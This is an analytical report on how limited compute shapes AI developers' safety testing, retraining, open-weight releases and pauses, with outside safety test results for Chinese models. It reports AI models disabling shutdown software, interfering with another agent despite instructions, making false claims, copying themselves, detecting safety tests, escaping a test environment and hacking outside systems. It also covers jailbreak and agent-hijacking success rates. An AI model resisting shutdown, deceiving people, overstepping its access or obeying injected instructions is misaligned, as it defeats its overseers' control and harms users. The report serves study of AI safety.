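Before releasing a model, a developer must decide how long to test it, which problems to fix first, and whether to publish the weights or offer the model only through its own service. Scarce compute can affect these decisions directly, because testing and retraining occupy chips that the developer wants for customers or for its next model. It can also affect them indirectly. A developer with few chips cannot serve many customers, so it has more to gain from letting other companies run its model. Its model is also usually weaker than the leading developers' models, and the developer may conclude that it is therefore harmless.

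### Customers and research

A successful release brings in customers, and serving them takes chips that the developer could otherwise use for research. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Lin had similarly said in January that delivery requirements took most of the Qwen team's compute.

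Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for customers and 30 for research. A popular release then raises customer demand by 15 units. If the developer meets all of that demand, research falls to 15 units, and a round of safety tests that needs 3 units takes up a fifth of research compute instead of a tenth. The developer can shorten the tests, delay its next model or turn customers away.

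Moonshot turned customers away, so customer demand does not automatically reduce the compute available for research. In their 2025 accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai reported using far more compute for research than for serving customers. Demand is therefore more likely to displace research at a company with a big cloud business, such as Alibaba, or one that has a sudden success. Neither Lin nor Moonshot has said that serving customers led to fewer safety tests.

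### Three weeks of retraining

Suppose tests show that a finished model will help people make explosives. To retrain the model and repeat the tests, the developer needs three weeks on one cluster, a group of connected chips that can work on a single job. The developer also needs all its chips for 12 weeks to build its next model.

If a developer with one cluster spends three weeks retraining a model, it finishes its next model after 15 weeks instead of 12. A developer with ten such clusters needs 120 cluster-weeks for its next model, and the same retraining raises the total to 123. If the work divides evenly, the ten clusters finish in 12.3 weeks, a delay of about two days.

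| | One cluster | Ten clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that retraining takes for three weeks | 100% | 10% |
| Delay to the current model | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Delay to the next model | 3 weeks | About 2 days |

The larger developer may also be able to release the current model sooner. If the three weeks consist of three separate week-long attempts, it could run all three at once and finish in a week.

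These figures assume both developers are repairing models of the same size. If the larger developer's model takes ten times as much compute to retrain, the repair fills all ten clusters and also delays the next model by three weeks. The figures also assume the repair fills a whole cluster, which is unlikely. The last round of safety training can take very little computation, and engineers would spend much of the three weeks finding the cause and writing new examples. If the repair used a tenth of the single cluster, the small developer would also lose only about two days. Its engineers might be harder to spare than its chips, since those who understand the fault may also be building the next model.

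Delays also reduce sales. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 podcast discussion, staff writer Aqib Zakaria said that Chinese developers want to ship each model quickly and earn money from it before they have to ship the next. He was discussing a scheme in which a developer would first share a powerful model with selected companies so they could fix security flaws. He said each week of waiting would lose money for a company that is presumably already short of cash. If a model sells well for 20 weeks before rivals overtake it, a three-week delay loses 15 percent of that time. A large lab would lose the same percentage but could rely on its savings and the income from its other products.

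### The Moonshot engineers

In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes meeting three senior Moonshot engineers in Beijing on April 26, 2026. Two worked on pre-training and the third led reinforcement learning. Everything about the company's set-up suggested to him that its compute was severely limited. The engineers put much of their effort into making training more efficient, and one thought it "unlikely" that they would catch up with the leading US labs.

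When Colville asked about catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI, one engineer said that Moonshot trained its models not to answer questions such as how to build a nuclear bomb. He said such safety testing was otherwise "overrated" because "We don't have the best model." Another engineer worried more about what AI might do to his own job. As far as the team knew, people were using its models only for good purposes.

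Colville also asked one of them whether Moonshot would publish the weights of a model with the same hacking skills as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. "Yes, probably," the engineer said, frowning, "but I'm not sure." Anthropic had announced that month that it would not release Mythos publicly.

Colville warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single one-hour meeting, in which Moonshot was trying to persuade a group of Western writers that it was reliable and open. He does not know how representative the three engineers were of the company's staff of about 400, and his notes do not record which of them said what. But a company that wants to appear trustworthy has no obvious reason to understate its concern about safety, so the engineers' indifference was probably sincere. It is unclear whether Moonshot's managers or any safety staff share that indifference.

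Colville attributes the lack of interest in safety to limited compute. The engineer's reason was that his company's model was not the best, and he did not complain that safety tests used too many chips. In his account, scarcity matters because it keeps Moonshot behind the leaders, which makes the tests seem unnecessary.

### Whether a weaker model is safe to release

The engineer's argument works if anyone who wants to do harm can already use a better model. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk writer, expects Chinese developers to reason this way about hacking. If US labs have released strong models without a disaster, a Chinese lab can tell itself that releasing one more would change little.

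But a criminal needs a model that will comply, and the leading labs put filters on their strongest models and can close users' accounts. A slightly weaker model without those protections may be more useful to a criminal. Zakaria pointed out that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 had annoyed many users, and he thought an unrestricted Chinese model could win them over. A model's danger therefore depends on how it compares with the best model that a malicious user can already run freely.

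Moonshot released K3 less than three months after the meeting. In benchmark results that Moonshot published, K3 generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5. US and UK government testers, however, found its hacking skills well below the frontier.

Being behind also only delays the problem. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. If the same lag held for the skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April, an open-weight model would have those skills by about October or November. A developer that relies on being behind needs to check how far behind it is at each release, which requires the tests the engineer called overrated.

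### Open weights and other companies' chips

Publishing a model's weights lets a developer reach more users than its own chips can serve. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that an open release would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" other companies had built. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its K3 model by July 27, and Chan expected hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer the model after that. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and access through its own service.

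Companies that host Moonshot's models pay for the chips, but they keep the revenue and compete for Moonshot's customers. A developer that is already turning customers away loses less revenue to hosts, because it didn't have the chips to serve some of those customers anyway. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose much more revenue than Moonshot by publishing the weights of their best models.

Free releases also bring a small company attention. One of the engineers told Colville that if Moonshot did not release its models for free, "no-one knows who we are". The engineers acknowledged that their marketing colleagues were more interested in closed models, which could bring in more revenue.

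Scarcity cannot be the only reason developers release models openly, as Chan himself says. The US introduced its export controls on advanced chips in 2022, but Moonshot kept its main models closed until it published Kimi K2 in July 2025. Meta had plenty of compute, and its 2023 release of Llama helped popularize open-weight language models. Ottinger has met Chinese researchers who learned their trade from open-source software and want to give something back, and she heard the phrase "this is in our blood". The Chinese government also encourages openness. President Xi Jinping praised it in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, and Zakaria read the speech as a warning to developers considering closing their models.

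### Why an open release is harder to correct

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter after release, block a customer or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, restricts or cuts off access for customers it finds breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, but keeps earning money from them while it investigates. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking those rules, according to The Indian Express.

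A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one. It also cannot make them run a filter, and it usually cannot see what they do with their copies. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, made this point in its newsletter in early 2025 by comparing Google's Gemini with DeepSeek's R1. Google had closed the accounts of people who misused Gemini, but nobody could cut off people who had downloaded R1.

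Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Zakaria estimated that running it would take about a dozen AI chips and a couple of million dollars. That rules out most individuals, but not a well-funded criminal group. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to hackers, but would first have to identify them.

Three weeks of retraining therefore matter more before an open release than before a closed one, because the developer may not be able to fix the fault later. Yet a developer with few chips has reasons both to publish the weights and to shorten the testing. OpenAI, which has far more compute and could sell ChatGPT in the meantime, delayed its own open-weight model in 2025. Altman announced a second delay in four weeks for more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, in the same week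 that Moonshot introduced K2.

Moonshot also planned to wait ten days after unveiling K3 before releasing its weights. Ottinger thought this might be a sign that Chinese labs were starting to consider the risks more carefully.

### Release pressure at labs with plenty of compute

Labs with plenty of compute sometimes hurry releases too, which suggests that scarcity is not the main cause. In early 2025 OpenAI released a research tool called Deep Research without a system card. The tool gave the public its first access to the full version of the o3 model, and the Center for AI Safety thought the release appeared to break OpenAI's voluntary commitment to publish safety reports with significant new models. The missing card shows that OpenAI did not have its report ready, but it does not show that OpenAI had skipped the tests. Three days earlier, OpenAI had hurried to release a smaller model,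 o3-mini, under pressure from DeepSeek, a developer with much less compute. The center's newsletter describes o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek's R1 model.

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. In its draft prospectus, quoted by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, the company called its overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". This claim is about competition and would hold however many chips Anthropic had.

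Overlapping releases need a lot of compute and leave little time for each model. Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning concerns AI systems that help build their successors, so it may become more relevant as Anthropic automates its research.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said his call was mainly about models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones, and that it expects such automation to be possible soon.

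### The pauses of 2026

The same labs also showed that they could hold back some of their work. Both did so after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic disclosed, the same month, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during hacking tests.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its strongest models, including Astra | Two weeks | To secure its training systems |
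| OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run for later versions of Astra | Until August 28 | To meet new safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, some longer | To add monitoring and isolate models better |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month | To protect its weights from theft |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved | Safety |

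The pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls after the first two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. When it restarted the large run, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It had also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

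During the pause, OpenAI had plenty of chips overall, but for a time few of them were in environments that met its strictest security standard. It allowed work on Astra only in those environments, so many jobs had to wait until it had moved them there. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first.

Anthropic also stopped some safety testing, suspending outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly pausing its own, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The tests had become dangerous because a third party had mistakenly left one test environment connected to the internet. In a later analysis, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". More compute would not necessarily have helped, since the checks did not include the kind of situation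 in which the models misbehaved. Anthropic has since added such a situation to its checks, a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no legitimate solution.

Anthropic delayed pre-training to protect the model's weights from theft. A developer that plans to release its weights openly has much less to protect, so it avoids this delay, but only because it has already accepted that anyone can have the model.

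### Whether a small developer could afford to pause

Pausing takes staff as well as chips. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that from early April, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. This work took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The 150 engineers were about 3 percent of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by the end of September, while the same number would be more than a third of Moonshot's staff.

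The financial cost of delaying a release depends on how long a developer can operate without revenue from the new model. In the 2025 periods their accounts cover, MiniMax spent about $29 million a month more than it earned, and Z.ai almost $50 million. If spending and revenue stayed level, a month's delay would add roughly that much to what each company needed from investors. Anthropic had a larger operating loss in the first half of 2026, about $116 million a month, but it also had more than $130 billion in the bank.

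DeepSeek could probably afford to pause training. If it has 20,000 chips, renting them for a month at Denain and Wu's prices would cost between $22 million and $44 million, less than 1 percent of the $7 billion it raised in June. Developers can also use training chips for other work during a pause. In July 2026 Moonshot was turning customers away and could have used any suitable training chips to serve them, so a short pause might have brought in money.

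Lost time is harder to make up. For a developer six and a half months behind the leaders, a month's pause adds 15 percent to the gap if the leaders keep working. The developer can recover some of that time by copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models, but other small developers can do the same. A pause could also make its next funding round much harder if a close rival released a model like K3 in the meantime. Z.ai's shares were down 45 percent on the month when K3 came out, according to ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, who said K3 was "not good news for them".

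Shelving a finished model is probably the hardest step for a small developer. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1, and by late October thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2. Each release matters less when a developer releases models often. In 2025, MiniMax spent money on research compute at a rate of about $94 million every six months. If it shelved the only important model from that work, it could keep what it had learned and retrain from an earlier stage, but it would have no new model to show customers or investors.

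Some developers with less compute could manage a pause of a few weeks, especially a partial one. A company with one cluster, one main model and little cash would find pausing much harder than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

### Other explanations

Competition explains some decisions better than scarcity does. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that commitments by one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft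 Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). More money did not remove the pressure, because Anthropic's rivals were raising money too.

Beliefs about risk account for the timing of the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in July 2026 because their own models had broken into outside systems, not because they had suddenly gained computing power. Moonshot's engineers, by contrast, knew of no harm from their models, and one of them worried more about jobs than about catastrophic risk. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks the Chinese public does too, and that the idea of catastrophic AI risk has not taken hold among them.

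Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings from AI company staff might be "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic approached the stock market. Publicity is a more plausible motive for a warning than for a month's delay in training, which can cost a company revenue. Anthropic also has some legal room to accept such costs. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

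In China, scarce computing power may discourage developers from doing more safety work than the law requires. Ottinger concluded from her conversations with Chinese researchers that they will make models "exactly as safe as is required by law" because they are short of compute. If she is right, the law determines how much safety work they do. Zakaria sees no system in the Chinese government for catching a dangerous model before its release, and doubts that regulators test models for hacking or biological skills. Zhang, however, suspects that the internet regulator learns more from its close contact with the labs than the written rules suggest.

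Ottinger's account is more convincing about the law than about computing power. Even a small developer has enough computing power to run simple automated tests. A shortage of chips is a better excuse for skipping long agent tests or repeated retraining. Company culture may explain some of the omissions that a chip shortage doesn't. Ottinger found Moonshot's staff relaxed and not very concerned about making money, and its culture healthier than MiniMax's, although both companies compete with US labs that have far more chips.

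## How models from developers with less computing power do in outside safety tests

Nine leading Chinese developers have published safety test results for only 31 of their 857 model releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Outside testers therefore supply most of the evidence about how safe these models are. Some tests measure how much harm a model could do, others measure how readily it helps someone with bad intentions, and others check whether it misbehaves on its own. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another. The main tests of small developers' models cover Chinese companies, so they provide little evidence about Mistral, Cohere or Ai2.

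### Hacking skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within about a week of its release in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in a part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. K3 never achieved the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

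The other test was the hacking exercise "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. With a limit of 100 million tokens, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. The testers could easily have missed K3's ability to finish, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time. A well-defended company would be harder to attack, since the simulated network has no defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

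K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The US models ran with their filters off because the testers wanted to compare skill. Anyone can use K3 much as the testers did, whereas customers of the US labs use models with the filters on.

The results are preliminary. K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. Even so, Moonshot had made progress since November 2025, when CAISI tested its Kimi K2 Thinking. That model solved 40 percent of the tasks in the hacking benchmark Cybench, no more than DeepSeek's V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5 percent. The November evaluation did not cover safeguards.

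### Refusing harmful requests

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, part of the US technology company Cisco, tried to get around the model's safety training with automated attacks. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that the attacks had a 100 percent success rate.

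In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the US models answered 8 percent. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on users' passwords. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, even though V3.1 was newer.

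By 2026, Chinese models' results in outside safety tests varied widely. In June, Neo Research, a safety testing group in Singapore, found that a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

GLM-5.2 had mixed results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the US ones.

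GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US models, whose developers keep their weights private. The US models can fail too, since attackers in a public contest that CAISI described hijacked each of 13 leading models at least once.

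DeepSeek also seems to have improved. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The improvements included its behavior in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier figures of 100 and 94 percent, because Fangcun mainly tested how the model behaves as an agent. DeepSeek's rate of refusing harmful requests may have improved much less.

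### Models that misbehave on their own

Fangcun also tested whether V4.1 Flash would allow itself to be shut down. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

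Both Chinese and American models show this kind of misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most cases came from controlled experiments, and Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a US non-profit, called the cases "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems."

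In one experiment, agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. They made false claims in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88 percent with Kimi K2, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*. The rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds. US models in the same experiment behaved similarly.

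The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, also found similar risks in Chinese and Western models when it assessed about 20 of them. It could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its middle "yellow" zone for biological and chemical dangers, and it called for more detailed study. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for hacking, manipulation and collusion between agents.

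Kimi K3 was also involved in an incident like those at the leading US labs. Frontier Security, a US company, said the model had escaped a test environment made by UK AISI but had not tried to break into other organisations' systems, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had tried to do so that summer. The US labs had plenty of computing power, but it did not prevent their incidents, which did more damage than Kimi K3's.

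### Why the results are hard to compare

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without adding filters. It tested the US models through their developers' services, with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal would face, but it is less useful for comparing safety training, because some of the US models' refusals of biology questions may have come from the filters. CAISI warns that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services could give different results. CAISI also ran the weights itself in the 2025 tests of DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

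Tests through a hosted service can be affected by the host's filters or by a change in the model version. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, found that some refusals reflected the filters of the company hosting the model. Its measures of misbehaviour and persuasion also changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service from October 4 to 25, but DeepSeek didn't release the version named in the results until October 17, so some of the tests may have used an earlier version.

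A model's capability also affects its safety scores, and low capability can make a model look either better or worse. A weak model may agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer, so CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. It found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A stronger model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. On Neo Research's measure of this tendency, Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 percent, Kimi K2.6 60 percent, GLM 5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, not better training. If this is right, tests probably overstate the safety of the leading labs' models more than that of DeepSeek's.

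The same model can give different results depending on the language of the test. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7 percent in English. The test measured political censorship, but refusal training could be just as uneven across languages. Chinese and foreign testers also tend to choose different subjects. CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, found that foreign evaluations emphasise malicious intent and the risks of the most advanced models, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A model trained mainly to meet China's content standard could therefore do well in Chinese tests and badly in CAISI's.

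The testers have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results made it clear "that American AI dominates". This does not make the measurements wrong, and CAISI took the useful precaution of fixing its list of benchmarks before its later test of DeepSeek V4. Developers have an even stronger interest in the results. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about two months behind the leading US models, while CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months. Fangcun took no money, free computing resources or special access from DeepSeek.

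Testers can also disagree when neither has an obvious bias. The security company F5 scores models on how well they resist jailbreaks and hidden instructions, with higher scores for safer models. In July 2026 it gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58, far below several other Chinese models, although CAISI had found the same model relatively robust. Either tester's result alone would be a poor guide to Z.ai's safety training.

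### What the tests reveal about compute

None of these tests relates a model's safety to its developer's budget. CAISI mentions Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million only as background. The researchers who attacked R1 warned that efficiency in training must not compromise safety, according to FM Magazine's *DeepSeek use comes with significant security risks, research finds*. But they did not measure whether DeepSeek's savings had weakened R1's safeguards.

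F5's scores can be set beside what is known about spending. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are full-year estimates.

| Model | Developer | F5 score, July 2026 | Developer's compute spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 93.08 | $6.8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 81.13 | Unknown |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | About 80 | About $240 million |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.80 | Unknown |
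| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 46.58 | About $384 million |

Of the three developers whose budgets are known, Anthropic spent the most and scored highest. It spent about 28 times as much as MiniMax and scored 13 points higher. Z.ai also spent more than MiniMax but scored more than 30 points lower. Three budgets are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that a small budget need not mean a low score. F5 concludes that neither a model's developer nor its capability reliably predicts how well it resists attack.

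Neo Research's results suggest the same thing. To Colville, Moonshot seemed severely short of compute, and its engineers thought most safety testing "overrated", yet its Kimi K2.6 withstood the attack that defeated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attack had been public for three years, so DeepSeek could have collected examples of it and trained V4 Pro to refuse them. A last round of safety training on a few thousand examples takes very little compute. DeepSeek's failure to do this, or to check that it had worked, seems to reflect low priority more than a shortage of chips. A shortage could matter more for newer or more complicated attacks, because finding them takes more testing.

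OpenAI's gpt-oss also helps to separate the effect of a developer's resources from the effect of publishing weights, because it is an open-weight model from a developer with plenty of compute. If the 8 percent in CAISI's 2025 comparison is a simple average of all four US models, including gpt-oss, then gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three answered none. DeepSeek's 94 percent would then be hard to explain by open weights alone. But the comparison cannot show whether OpenAI's advantage came from compute, staff, experience or greater concern about misuse.

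To isolate the effect of compute, a researcher would need to test several models from each developer in the same languages, either all with filters or all without. The researcher would also have to compare models of similar capability and know what each developer spent. Among the small Chinese developers, only MiniMax and Z.ai have published accounts that make this possible. Following one developer over time would avoid some of these problems, but other things could change along with its resources. DeepSeek, for instance, raised $7 billion between V4 and V4.1 Flash, but it could also have changed its training methods or its attitude to safety.

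### Lower capability and the lag behind the frontier

A weakly protected model is less dangerous if the attacks it attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a well-protected model helps with 8 percent of malicious requests and succeeds at half of the difficult attacks it attempts. A criminal who tries once has a 4 percent chance of success. If a weakly protected model helps with 94 percent of requests but succeeds at only 4 percent of attacks, the chance is similar, at 3.8 percent. The 8 and 94 percent figures come from CAISI's 2025 tests, but the success rates are invented.

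If the second model then becomes as skilled as the first, the chance rises to 47 percent. The same weak safeguards matter much more once the model can carry out the attack. Repeated attempts increase the difference further, because nobody can cut off a person running downloaded weights.

How long a weak model stays relatively harmless depends on its lag behind the leaders. CAISI estimates the lag by treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It fits a single number for each model's ability and another for each task's difficulty, using the formula

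chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then looks for the date when the leading US models had the same ability as the model it is testing. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, close to the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

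Other measurements give different lags:

| Source of estimate | Chinese or open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Neo Research | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, compared with Mythos | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | Leading open-weight models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
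| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The GLM-5.2 rows show the number of months between the release of the US model CAISI found most similar and the release of GLM-5.2. UK AISI's range comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which puts the lag at the start of 2025 at six to ten months. The lag in hacking skill has probably shrunk since then, although the two ranges overlap.

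A lag measured on short tasks may understate the lag on long ones. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow hacking skills and on attacks against simulated networks, which require planning and carrying out many steps. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the gap was larger on one set of the network tests than on the narrow tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models can look strong on the surface but lack some of the leading models' ability to generalise. K3's results fit this description. It placed third in the world in a general ranking in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but could not complete the hardest step in ExploitBench.

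By September K3 had fallen to ninth on that ranking because other companies had released better models. But it had already completed "The Last Ones" once, which only four publicly released closed models had done before in the institutes' tests.

A lag of a few months gives defenders time to use the leading models to find and fix flaws before criminals can use similar capabilities without safeguards, though UK AISI calls this window short. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models pose increasing risk as they become more capable, and warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour.

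Slow testing can use up much of that time. A former US official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

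## Sharing safety methods, tests and computing power

A developer with little compute saves money when someone else has already paid for a method, a test or a filter. For example, British and American taxpayers paid for the tests of Kimi K3, and Moonshot got the results for free. But sharing covers only part of the cost, because someone still has to train, test and monitor each new model.

| Safety work | What developers can share | What each developer must pay for itself |
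|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Methods, examples, software | Training its own model, and retraining it after a failure |
| Safety evaluation | Questions, simulated networks, scoring programs | Running the tests on each version and finding the cause of failures |
| Safeguards | Written rules, trained filters | Running the filters on its own traffic |
| Safety research | Papers and tools | Checking that a result holds for its own model |

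Sharing lowers the fixed cost in the earlier cost formula, but not the part that grows with the developer's budget. Suppose a filter costs $2 million to build and $200,000 to adapt to another company's model. Ten developers who each build their own spend $20 million in total. If one builds the filter and nine adapt it, they spend $3.8 million in total, but each still has to pay to run it.

Publishing tests and filters also weakens them. A test becomes less informative once developers train on its questions, and an attacker who downloads a filter can practise getting past it without being noticed. Testers can prevent training on their questions by keeping them secret, but then they have to run the tests themselves.

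### Methods, test sets and filters

Anthropic paid for the study in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for better safety training, and it published the software that ran the agents. Anyone can use the software but has to pay for the agents and chips. None of the small developers discussed here appears to have reported using it. Anthropic bars majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, so most Chinese developers would need a different model to run the search.

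Small developers use public test sets. Z.ai's hacking score for GLM-5 comes from CyberGym, for which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley turned about 1,500 real software flaws into test tasks. Z.ai only had to pay to run its model on them. DeepSeek reported R1's results on several public safety tests when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model in September 2025.

OpenAI paid to develop gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety model whose licence allows commercial use. Labs other than the largest also share safety models. Alibaba, for example, has released Qwen3Guard, a family of open filters whose smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters and takes little compute to run.

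Companies that host other developers' open-weight models could use these filters too. Anzen Research found that some of Kimi K3's refusals came from the host's filters, so a host's customers can get protection that the developer did not pay for. There is little public evidence about which filters hosts and small developers use.

### Testing by governments and commercial assessors

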